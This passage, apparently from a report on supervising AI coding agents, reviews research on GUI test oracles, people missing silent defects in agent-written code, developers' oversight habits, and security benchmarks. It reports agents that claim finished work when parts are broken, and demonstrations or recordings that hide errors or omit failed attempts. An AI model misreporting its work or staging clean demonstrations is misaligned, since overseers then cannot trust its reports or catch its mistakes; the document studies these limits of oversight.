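Trautsch (2019), in *An Analysis of the Differences between Unit and Integration Tests*, examined 17 Java projects to see whether unit tests catch different types of mistake from integration tests, which exercise several units together. Trautsch seeded 627,507 faults and counted how many each kind of test caught per thousand lines of test code, so that integration tests would not score higher just because a project had more of them.

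Integration tests scored somewhat higher on average than unit tests. The scores were 574 and 479 under one industry definition of a unit test, and almost equal, at 446 and 431, under the developers' own labels. For the faults hardest to catch, unit tests had the higher averages. None of these differences was statistically significant. Trautsch also found no significant differences after sorting the faults into mistakes of computation, data, interfaces between units, and logic. The results therefore don't support the textbook claim that integration tests mainly find mistakes in the interfaces.

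This doesn't show that the two kinds of test are equally good. Trautsch ran 30 comparisons and therefore required a strict significance level of 0.0002. With that threshold, only 17 projects and scores that varied widely between them, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The two kinds of test also caught largely different faults. Going by the developers' labels, only about a quarter of all the faults caught were caught by both, so a project that dropped either kind would miss many faults.

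Trautsch did confirm one advantage of unit tests, which is that they make it easier to find the source of a mistake. But the thesis has little bearing on previews, because an integration test still calls code directly and compares values, without requiring the result to appear on a screen.

### The missing comparison

Some researchers have turned tests of a whole program into smaller ones, which comes closer to a direct comparison of the two kinds. Their method, called carving, records a run of the program and extracts calls that a test can repeat separately. *Carving Parameterized Unit Tests* (Kampmann and Zeller, 2018) reports that the smaller tests ran 30 times faster on average than the originals. When a smaller test fails, the method tries to reproduce the failure in the whole program, which filters out false alarms.

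*Carving UI Tests to Generate API Tests and API Specification* (2023) does something similar for websites, with tests that send requests straight to the server instead of going through the page. These tests ran much faster with a negligible loss of code coverage. But coverage only measures which lines ran, and a test can run a faulty line and still pass.

No study comparing UI-level and unit-level tests on the same real faults has turned up, for either websites or mobile apps. Such a study would need applications with a screen, a database and a known fix for each fault. Two teams who did not know the faults would get the same number of hours to write tests, one team testing through the interface and the other calling the code directly. Both sets of tests would also need to run several times on the corrected application, to count false alarms and flaky results.

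The study should count faults rather than runs, so that one bug cannot dominate the total as it did in the compiler experiment. It would also need many faults. Suppose that, out of 100 faults, both sets of tests catch 35, only the unit-level tests catch 25, only the UI-level tests catch 15, and neither catches the remaining 25. The unit-level tests catch 60 in total and the UI-level tests catch 50, but only the 40 faults caught by one set alone help show which method is better. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would still occur about 15% of the time. With 400 faults in the same proportions, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

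For each fault, the researchers would also record at which of the four steps it stopped, and compare the stored data, outgoing payments and screen with those of the corrected application. It would be especially useful for a supervisor to know how many faults produce wrong data while the screen still matches the corrected application's. No UI-level test could catch those faults on the pages it visited, and neither could a person watching the same pages.

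## How much of the screen is checked, and when

A test catches an error on the screen only if it checks the right part of the screen while the error is there. Researchers who study graphical programs have measured how much this matters by repeating the same clicks on the same faulty programs and changing only how much of the screen the test compared and how often. A supervisor's view of an agent's work varies in the same two ways, since the agent may send a cropped picture of the final page or a recording of the whole session.

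### The same clicks, checked in six ways

The most direct evidence comes from Xie and Memon's *Designing and comparing automated test oracles for GUI-based software applications* (2007). They planted 100 faults in each of four office programs and ran 600 tests. Each test performed a series of actions, such as clicking a button or choosing from a menu.

An automated test needs a record of the correct screen to compare against. *What Test Oracle Should I Use for Effective GUI Testing?*, by Memon, Banerjee and Nagarajan, describes how an earlier version of the experiment obtained one. Software ran the test on the original program and stored a description of the screen, then ran the same test on a faulty copy and reported any difference. The description is a set of triples, each made up of a widget (one element of the screen, such as a button or a text field), a property and a value. On the clinic's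 site, two triples would be (refund message, text, "Refund issued") and (refund message, colour, green).

Xie and Memon compared six oracles, which checked one widget, everything in the active window, or everything in all windows, either after every action or only at the end. They found that tests with weak oracles lost a significant part of their ability to detect faults. In the earlier version of the experiment, about 1,100 tests detected at least one fault when they checked one widget after every action, and almost 2,000 did when they checked the active window or more. The actions and the faults were the same, so the difference comes from the checking alone.

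Checking only the widget that the test has just used works badly because most actions have their effect elsewhere. Pressing "Cancel booking" on the clinic's site changes the calendar, the list of bookings and the message at the top, but not the button itself. Meiklejohn's browser tests, which checked that a button existed, had a similar weakness.

Running more tests doesn't make up for checking too little of the screen. In *Studying the Fault-Detection Effectiveness of GUI Test Cases for Rapidly Evolving Software*, Memon and Xie tried short tests that a development team could run every night, using five office programs with 200 planted faults each. In the presentation program, sets of 2,000 tests that checked one widget were much worse at finding faults than sets of 100 tests that checked the active window. Checking more than the active window helped only a little. In the earlier experiment,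 too, checking hidden windows brought no significant improvement over checking the visible ones.

This is a reason for supervisors to prefer full-page pictures. Devin's recordings zoom in on each click, which makes the click easy to follow but can crop out the place where its effect appears. If cancelling one appointment also removed the next one from the calendar, a close-up of the cancel button and the green message would not show the error.

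### Faults that no test caught

In the experiment with nightly tests, the five oracles together caught many of the planted faults in every program except the spreadsheet, but some faults escaped all five, including the most thorough.

This happened even though the researchers were trying to plant faults in the interface. Memon and colleagues define an interface fault as one that shows on the visible interface at some point while the program runs, and they admit that some of their planted faults might never show there.

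The nightly tests also left parts of the programs unrun, and no oracle could have found faults there. The tests never triggered the errors that the programs' error-handling code was written for, and this code made up 5% to 10% of the programs. The researchers also cleared stored information, such as the list of recently opened files, before each test, so the code that used it never ran. A fresh preview with an empty database also fails to run code that depends on stored data.

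Xie and Memon's oracles check only the interface, not the database operations behind it. If a button saves a record incorrectly but the screen then looks right, all six oracles pass it. Checking more windows, or checking them more often, can't reveal an error that doesn't appear in any of them. The same limit applies to the clinic's refund once the page sends it to the payment service.

### Errors that come and go

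Suppose patients on the clinic's site have to confirm a cancellation in a small window that shows the amount. The manager tries this with a discounted booking for which the patient paid 40 euros.

| Action | Correct site shows | Faulty site shows | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the booking | Deposit paid: 40 euros | Deposit paid: 40 euros | Yes |
| Press "Cancel booking" | "You will get back 40 euros" | "You will get back 50 euros" | No |
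| Press "Confirm" | "Refund issued" | "Refund issued" | Yes |

The mistake is on the screen only while the small window is open. Memon and Xie call this a transient error in *Using Transient/Persistent Errors to Develop Automated Test Oracles for Event-driven Software*. Let *S*ᵢ be the correct screen after action *i* and *A*ᵢ the actual one. There is an error after action *i* if *A*ᵢ ≠ *S*ᵢ. The error is transient if the two match again after some later action, and persistent if they differ from some action until the test ends. An error can also disappear and come back, so the result of a check at the end depends only on whether the final actual screen matches the final correct one.

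This resembles failed error propagation, but the screen can return to normal while the program's data stays wrong. In the example, the window closes and the page looks right again, but the payment service still sends 50 euros.

To find out how common transient errors are, Memon and Xie planted 200 faults in each of three programs: a word processor, a spreadsheet and a paint program. They ran 819 tests of up to about 50 actions each and compared the screen with the correct one after every action. Many of the errors were transient, and in many tests the screen was wrong for only a short stretch. Every kind of planted fault produced both transient and persistent errors, so the result did not depend on an unusual choice of faults.

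Mismatches often appeared when a faulty window opened and disappeared when it closed. On a website, moving to another page can also remove a mismatch. The clinic's office page may show the wrong takings while the manager is on it, but a screenshot taken after the manager returns to the calendar will not show the error.

### Why some experiments found that a final check was enough

Other results by the same group seem to contradict this. In both the nightly-test experiment and the earlier one, checking all windows once at the end found about as many faults as checking after every action. Xie and Memon likewise found that a thorough check at the end was often the most effective for the effort involved, though certain tests could detect a fault only during a small "window of opportunity".

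Test length explains some of the difference. The nightly tests had at most three main actions, which left little time for an error to appear and vanish. The tests in the study of transient errors were often much longer.

The way the researchers counted probably matters more. In the comparisons that favoured a final check, a fault counted as found if any test in the collection caught it. In the study of transient errors, each test on each faulty copy counted separately. Suppose 60 tests bring a certain fault onto the screen, and each has a 10% chance of ending while the error is still there. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 60 final checks miss the fault is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. The final check therefore looks as good as the continuous one when results are counted by fault, even though it has a 90% chance of missing the error in any single test.

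A supervisor usually gets only one session or a handful, like someone with one test. The study of transient errors is therefore the better guide for supervisors, although a company with thousands of automated tests could reasonably save money by checking only at the end.

### A final screenshot and a recording

A final screenshot shows the screen only after the last action. A full recording of the same session also shows every earlier screen, so it can capture errors that appear and then disappear. In the cancellation example, the wrong amount would be in the recording but not in the final screenshot. A manager who clicks through the live site also sees these intermediate screens and can stop to read them.

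The advantage shrinks if someone edits the recording. An agent that presses "Confirm" as soon as the small window opens may leave the amount on the screen for only a fraction of a second. Devin's software shortens idle time, which makes the video pleasant to watch but could remove the pause in which a viewer would have read the amount. Cursor's agent starts recording only after its own test has succeeded, so the video omits any error that appeared and then disappeared during earlier attempts.

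A few well-timed screenshots may reveal nearly as many errors as a video. Memon and Xie built an oracle that compared the screens only when a window that demands an answer opened or closed, and once more at the end. It reported almost as many errors as an oracle that checked after every action, and needed much less time and storage. A supervisor could ask an agent for screenshots at the same moments. Another just before each window closes would also be sensible, since typing into a window can change what it shows.

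A recording can't make up for a badly chosen session. For example, if the agent cancels a full-price booking, the small window correctly shows 50 euros and the video contains no errors.

### How much of the program's state to check

Li and Offutt also studied how much to check and how often, but for the values inside a program instead of the picture on the screen. They derived their tests from a model, a diagram of a program's states and the steps between them. A clinic booking, for example, can be "open", "confirmed" or "cancelled". Each state in the model can have an invariant, a condition that must always hold in that state. A useful invariant for "cancelled" would be that the refund equals the amount the clinic owes the patient.

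Li and Offutt (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, compared six ways of checking a program's values with two simpler methods, one that detected only crashes and one that checked invariants. They concluded that testers should check for more than crashes, but that checking more of the program's state did not always reveal more failures. Checking several times was slightly better than checking once. They recommended that testers with little time check the invariants, and that others also check the program's outputs and the objects passed to it as inputs.

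*Test oracle strategies for model-based testing* defines ten new methods for the later experiment. Checking for crashes alone was again ineffective, while checking part of the state revealed nearly as many failures as checking all of it. This time, checking less often was as effective as checking more often.

Timing matters little here, even though many errors on a screen are transient, probably because programs keep their data after their windows close. For example, a wrong refund stays in the payment record after the confirmation window has gone. If this explanation is right, a supervisor can check stored records once, at the end, but needs to see the screens as they appear.

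The finding about partial state suggests that a busy supervisor could check a few well-chosen values instead of everything. But a preview shouldn't be treated as this kind of check, because a web designer selects what to show according to what patients need, not to find failures as Li and Offutt's methods did. A site that loads without an error message has passed little more than the crash check, which was the weakest method in both experiments.

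Choosing the right part to check is also hard. Baral and Offutt examined 93 tests from Li and Offutt's later experiment and found that 28 missed a wrong output. Baral and Offutt then asked new groups to write tests for two small programs, a scheduler for retaking quizzes and a calendar. Each program had five faults and printed its output as text. The table counts each test once for every fault that made the output wrong.

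| Who wrote the tests | Program | Cases with wrong output | Cases the test caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Quiz scheduler | 27 | 8 |
| Students | Calendar | 163 | 116 |
| Professionals | Quiz scheduler | 14 | 1 |

The professionals' result comes from very few cases and doesn't show that they are worse than students. Still, all of this output was plain text that a person could read in full. Some testers checked too little of it, and others were wrong about what the correct output was. One fault gave August 30 days, and some testers copied that into their tests as the expected result.

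### Which way the limits point

The interface experiments used office programs that students at the University of Maryland had written in Java. Memon and Xie point out that almost all the code in the experiment with nightly tests was for the interface, with no complex logic behind it, and that results would differ for programs with complex logic and a simple interface. The clinic's site is closer to the second kind. More of its mistakes can be in payments, permissions and scheduled jobs, so the experiments probably overestimate how many of its mistakes a preview would reveal.

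The choice of faults has the same effect. The researchers in the nightly experiment aimed their faults at the interface and planted them only in code that between 20% and 80% of their tests ran. This excluded code that almost no test reached, where a mistake can most easily go unnoticed in a demonstration.

The automated oracle could also compare every property of the screen with its correct value, so it would report a total of 3,460 euros instead of 3,420 as readily as a blank page. The clinic's manager has no correct version to compare with and must work out what the total should be, so here too the experiments overestimate what a person would notice. The oracle could also read windows hidden behind other windows, which a person looking at the screen cannot do.

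However, a person has an advantage in checking appearance. The nightly tests ignored the position, width and height of widgets because the windows opened in a different place each time, so they would have missed a button that covered a date. They also missed faults that changed the style of the text, and in the spreadsheet program they did not check the contents of the cells, which any user would look at first. The experiments therefore underestimate what a preview can reveal about layout and about content the software could not read.

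The effect of the test actions is harder to judge. The number of faults that a generated test catches does not predict how many a demonstration will reveal, because a person who knows the clinic's rules can choose a more revealing booking than a program that generates clicks, and an agent trying to produce a clean recording can choose a less revealing one. The totals for a whole collection of tests almost certainly overestimate what a supervisor would catch in a single session, since few supervisors will try anything like 600 sequences of actions.

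The experiments also provide little evidence about things an agent forgot to build, because the researchers started with finished programs and made small changes to existing lines, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than". Such changes to comparisons made up 323 of the 600 faults in the study of transient errors. Someone who planned to use a feature may notice at once that its button is missing, but even a full recording of every ordinary visit would not reveal the missing check on the clinic's patient records.

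## How well people notice defects that nothing signals

Unlike the software in the interface experiments, a supervisor has no correct copy of the screen to compare with. Supervisors usually look for a mistake only when they already suspect one, and finished work that runs without errors gives them little reason to suspect any.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find such mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function, such as one that builds class rosters or adds up members' charges. Participants had a written list of requirements. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could hand in a function only after it passed a set of supplied checks, and the instructions warned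 that these checks covered only basic functionality.

The researchers decided in advance what the agent would write. Each participant got two correct functions and two that had a mistake that made the checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect, a mistake that broke a requirement but passed the checks. One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which leaves 71 cases. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%).

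### Where the checking stopped

Few participants relied on the supplied checks alone. Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test inputs and edits to work out how far each case progressed.

| Stage reached | Cases | Unresolved cases that ended here |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied checks passed | 71 | 6 |
| Some further check | 65 | 23 |
| A check relevant to the requirements | 40 | 5 |
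| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Defect recognised | 30 | 4 |
| Defect fixed | 26 | |

In two more cases, participants fixed the defect by another route, at least once by reading the code.

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never had any evidence of the defect. Studying the results more closely would not have helped these participants, because none of their results was wrong. The 23 who made only general checks typically reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for.

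Once the evidence existed, people recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases (86%), compared with the 40% assumed in the invented example of the clinic's monthly takings. But most had produced the evidence themselves while testing a particular requirement, so they had some idea of what the answer should be. Someone watching a recording of another person's test would probably recognise fewer defects.

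### A test that exposes the missing refunds

In one task, the function had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's code also ignored refunds, the same fault as on the clinic's office page. The invented amounts below show why some sensible tests miss this fault.

| Test | Correct total | Faulty total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
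| Approved charge of 50, cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

The test with the cancelled charge checks a real requirement, and the code passes because it handles cancellations correctly. Only a test with a refund exposes the defect. If the refund equals the charge, the right answer is also obvious, because the total must be zero. A refund of 13.70 against charges of 212.45 would expose the same defect, but only to someone who did the subtraction.

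Nine of the 12 participants who got this defect fixed it, the best result for any task.

### Differences between tasks and people

| What the agent's code did wrong | Resolved | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Dropped members from the second class they attended | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Kept a machine's first listed status, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
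| Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Listed "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

With about 12 people per task, each of these rates is rough, but chance alone would not usually produce a spread from 8% to 75%. The overall 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose.

The hardest defect was a one-character error. The code should have merged two classes only if the second began before the first ended, but it also merged them if the second began exactly when the first ended. To expose this, a participant had to try back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten.

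Programming skill seems to have helped. Participants who called themselves beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at finding an agent's mistakes.

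### Confidence is a poor guide

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they gave a 4 or a 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when participants had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. Asking participants whether they were sure would therefore have revealed very little about whether they had missed the defect. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident either.

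Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and these ratings were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people resolved one of their silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. Finding a defect may also have made people feel more thorough.

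Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. The researchers also recorded eye movements, pulse and breathing, but none of these reliably predicted whether someone would miss a defect.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 before. They made extra checks about as often, but more of those checks concerned the requirements, and participants were better at recognising what they found. Their confidence hardly changed. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions.

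A supervisor who approves an agent's work rarely finds out a few minutes later what they missed. So for someone with no reason to be suspicious, the first-round rate of 28% is probably a better guide than the overall rate of 39%.

### The effect of a visible failure

People seem to check more carefully after they have seen the AI fail. Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One had caught an AI citing an article that didn't exist, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things.

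In the experiment, the effect of failing checks may have been brief. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

The figure of 1 in 11 comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The two groups also had a different mix of tasks, although the gap in their results remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. People who had a correct task in between always got the silent defect as the last of three tasks, so they may have been more tired. Across the whole experiment, people resolved roughly four in ten silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure.

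If the effect is real, it counts against polished demonstrations like Cursor's, where the reviewer never sees a failure that might prompt a closer look.

### Judging checks written by an AI

To spare people this work, the AI can write checks for a person to confirm. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well that works. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a given condition doesn't hold at that point. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds professionals, short functions with assertions that older AI models had written. The functions were correct, and the programmers had to decide whether each assertion described them accurately.

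Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when they were wrong.

One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it should return a single 1. The incorrect assertion did not remove repeats from the first list, so it expected 1, 1 and would have rejected the right answer. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error, although 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

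Suppose that 20 out of 100 assertions are wrong. Programmers with these detection rates would approve about 59 of the 80 correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Their review would lower the error rate only from 20% to about 15% (10 of the 69 approved assertions). This weakness also matters when companies train AI models on human approval.

Explanations in ordinary language did not help. Programmers judged less accurately with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with exact comments, and they were more confident with these incomplete comments than with no comment at all. Devin's captions, such as "Feature confirmed working", are similarly brief and incomplete. It is not known whether they affect viewers the same way, but it would be unwise to count them as evidence.

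Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. The experiment didn't involve fixing anything, so the extra time went into judging. Ten other developers explained their reasoning aloud. They had usually worked through a counterexample when they decided that an assertion was wrong. They made the wrong judgment in 7 of the 12 cases where they relied on intuition.

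Kaufman and Murali found no sign that experienced programmers judged more accurately, but skill seemed to matter for the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. The results differ possibly because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to invent their own tests, which may take more programming skill than judging a single line. But the groups at either end of the skill range in that study were so small that the two studies may not disagree.

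### From these tasks to a preview

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had the code, written requirements and a place to run tests, so none of them had to work from a preview. Most of the failures in the experiment happened because participants lacked the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and someone with only a recording cannot produce new evidence.

Some of the six defects might have been easier to see on a finished page. A gym's timetable is full of back-to-back classes, so merging them could turn a whole morning into one long block. The tags "HIIT" and "hiit" would appear next to each other. A name missing from a class roster is much harder to notice, unless the viewer knows who should be there.

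The clinic's manager also knows the clinic's rules from daily work and has their own money at stake, advantages that the participants lacked. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not seem worth as much effort as a serious task.

Other features of the experiment probably made detection easier than it is in practice. Each task involved one function with at most one planted mistake, whereas a supervisor has to divide their attention across a whole product. The 39% is the share of planted defects that people caught, so it does not measure how often real agents leave such defects behind.

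We found no experiment that shows people only a preview and counts how many silent defects they catch. A person who can't program and has only a recording would probably catch fewer than 28% of them, except for defects that are visible at a glance.

### How people check agents' work in practice

Studies outside the laboratory mostly record what people say they do, so they show which checks are common but not how many mistakes those checks catch. People may also remember being more careful than they were.

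In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts by researchers who had used an AI tool for a programming task. The most common check was running the code, which about 53% mentioned. Another 23% mentioned inspecting its output, 19% reading it, 3% automated tests and 2% a review by another person. These are minimum figures, because the analysis counted only checks that people explicitly described. Scientists often don't know in advance what the right result looks like, so running a program and getting a plausible number is weak evidence that the code is correct.

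In these accounts, too, people's confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task.

Users of vibe coding have similar habits. In a study by Fawzy and colleagues, professionals, novices and people with no training all tended to agree that they usually run the code once to see if it works. The groups differed more when something went wrong, and those without training were more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code. People who spent more time programming without AI checked AI-generated code more often, and once the analysis accounted for this, it no longer mattered which group they belonged to.

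Some regular users look only at the visible result. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one user who described asking an agent to build something, trying a few functions and moving on without reading the code. Another interviewee paid little attention to what the agent was doing "unless it is not working", and a silent defect gives such a user no reason to look.

Experienced developers check more, but they also take shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* made the same assumption after the supplied checks passed, despite the warning that those checks covered only the basics.

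In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. To review an agent's code, 63% compared the output with the requirements, 56% read the changes and 38% relied on automated tests. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. In addition, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

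Developers who read the code carefully did not always check what the agent did while writing it. Agents ask permission for actions such as running a command or opening a file with passwords, and these actions can have effects that do not appear in the code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not significant. Only 20% of all respondents kept or examined a log of the agent's actions.

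Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because frequent users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

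Working in smaller steps gives people more chances to notice a mistake. For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 professional developers use an agent on 33 real problems in software they had worked on before. The developers solved about half, and those who worked piece by piece did better than those who asked for the whole solution at once. The agent ran on a model that is now old, so the success rate is weak evidence about current agents. But a supervisor who receives only the finished product still misses the chances these developers had to step in along the way.

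*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that experts sometimes judge by appearance. The researchers observed 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. Of the 13, the nine who were working in their own field with agent-written code all reviewed every change.

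Three others let the agent lead on unfamiliar tasks. They followed its decisions closely, and two refused to let it install additional packages. But none of them, including one who was building a login system, reviewed the changes to the code. They judged the finished work mainly by using it through its interface, and one also used a debugger.

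## Security flaws

With its missing access check on patient records, the clinic's site does everything the manager asked for and also permits something nobody asked for.

When the manager tries out a feature, they test a small part of what they want the site to do. Security requires that the site be unable to do anything it must never do, and a site can fail this requirement even when every feature works. A request such as "patients can view their records" describes only what the manager wants, so the agent has to work out for itself what the site must never do.

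### Trying what the site should refuse

Suppose the clinic has 400 patients with one record each. Leaving staff aside, there are 400 × 400 = 160,000 combinations of visitor and record. The site should allow 400 of them and refuse the other 159,600. Ordinary use covers only the 400 allowed combinations, so it never tests whether the site refuses the rest.

If the code has no check at all on whether a patient may see a record, the manager can expose the fault in one attempt by signing in as one trial patient and requesting another's record. She needs a live site for this, because an agent's recording of the records page would normally show a patient opening their own record.

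If the site refuses, the manager has evidence that one route to the record is protected. There may be others, such as a printable version, an invoice and the request that cancels a booking, and the agent may have written the check for one route but left it out of another. Testing four routes with three kinds of unauthorized visitor (a stranger, another patient and a former employee) would take 12 attempts, none of which would be part of a normal demonstration.

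Hiding the link to a page doesn't block access to it. For example, a menu for patients may have no link to the office page, but a patient who knows the page's address may still be able to open it. A screenshot of the menu looks the same whether or not the page is blocked.

### When one run cannot settle the question

A single run can reveal the missing check, if someone picks the right run. Clarkson and Schneider showed in *Hyperproperties* (2010) that some security requirements are harder to test. They call the record of one run a trace, and describe a system by the set *T* of all the traces it can produce. An ordinary property is a set *P* of acceptable traces, and the system has the property if *T* ⊆ *P*. For example, one bad run refutes the property "No patient opens another patient's record", but good runs can't prove it while other runs remain untried.

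Now suppose the clinic's site has a page for forgotten passwords, and a stranger types in Anna's e-mail address. If Anna is a patient, the page replies "We have sent you a link". If she isn't, it replies "We do not know this address". Because the replies differ, the stranger learns whether Anna is a patient of the clinic. Each reply is true and helpful on its own, so the flaw appears only when someone compares the two.

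The requirement here is that the stranger sees the same thing whether or not Anna is a patient. If in(*t*) is what the stranger types in run *t* and out(*t*) is what the stranger sees, then for all runs *t* and *t*′ in *T*:

in(*t*) = in(*t*′) ⇒ out(*t*) = out(*t*′)

Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. It is a set *H* of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if the system's own set of traces, *T*, is a member of *H*. Two runs can show that the system violates this requirement, but a single run can't show whether it does, even if the recording of the password page is complete and accurate. To find a violation, a supervisor would need two recordings, one made with Anna on the patient list and one without her, with everything else kept the same.

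### How often working code is insecure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for measuring how often agents leave security flaws in working code. It contains 186 feature requests for real open-source Python projects. Each request describes what the feature should do and gives no security guidance.

The construction matters for reading the results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in an earlier version of the paper, which had 200 tasks. They started from a change in which a project's developers had repaired a security flaw, went back to the version just before the repair, and deleted the whole feature that contained the flaw. An agent then had to write the feature again. Afterwards they ran two sets of tests written by the project's developers: the functional tests that existed before the repair, and the security tests that arrived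 with it. They kept a task only if the tests gave these results on three versions of the project:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Developers' first version, with the flaw | Pass | Fail |
| Developers' repaired version | Pass | Pass |

The middle row means that, for every task, a version with the flaw had already passed the functional tests. Those tests were fairly extensive. In the earlier version of the benchmark, a task had an average of 69 functional tests and fewer than four security tests.

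Zhao and colleagues tested 12 combinations of agent and model. SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working code. Its solutions passed the functional tests on 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of all its solutions also passed the security tests. Of the 106 solutions that worked, 22 were secure and 84 (about 79%) failed the security tests. Across all 12 combinations, the average share of secure solutions was below 10%.

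The researchers chose each task because human programmers had introduced a vulnerability there, so the tasks are not a sample of everyday programming, and the humans' first versions would score 100% on function and 0% on security. The 79.3% shows that where people have made a security mistake before, the agent usually makes the same mistake, and the feature still works. It doesn't measure how many of an agent's features are insecure in general, or show that agents are worse than people. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because a solution counts as secure if it avoids the one flaw the developers had repaired, even if it has others.

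A second benchmark, *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found similar results in C and C++. It took 105 tasks from 41 open-source projects and recreated the situation in which human developers had first introduced each vulnerability, so that agents could be compared fairly with people. It checked the agents' code with both tests and static analysis, which examines code without running it. The best of five agents produced code that was both correct and secure in 23.8% of the tasks. That is twice the SusVibes figure, but the difference means little because the two benchmarks used different models, languages and checks.

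### What newer models score

Claude 4 Sonnet is now an old model, but Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has run newer ones on the SusVibes tasks throughout 2026. The table's spring figures come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, the September figures from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, and the November figures from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

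| Agent and model | Tested in | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.2 | November | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43% |

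Security has clearly improved, by a factor of more than four between the first row and the last. But in the last row, for Fable 5.2, the insecure share fell only because fewer working solutions were left to count. Endor Labs removes solutions in which the model recalled the project's real repair from its training data, and it removed 63 for Fable 5.2. The share of secure solutions was 36.9%, which was also Fable 5.1's share by November.

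*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) gives evidence that some solutions were recalled, including long comments from the original repair that reappeared word for word. A user who needs secure code won't care whether the model recalled it, but the scores without recalled solutions are the better guide to the clinic's site, which didn't exist until this week and has no published repair. Even with recalled solutions included, half of the working solutions by another recent model, Opus 5, were insecure. Endor Labs had also told the agents to follow good security practice, which many users would not think to ask for.

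Haynes describes a flaw that shows how little insecure code can differ from secure code. When Vyper, a compiler for programs that run on blockchains, copies a list, it must copy the contents before it records the new length. If it records the length first, a later check uses the wrong length and lets a program reach memory it shouldn't. If someone swapped those two lines back to the insecure order, every functional test in the project would still pass.

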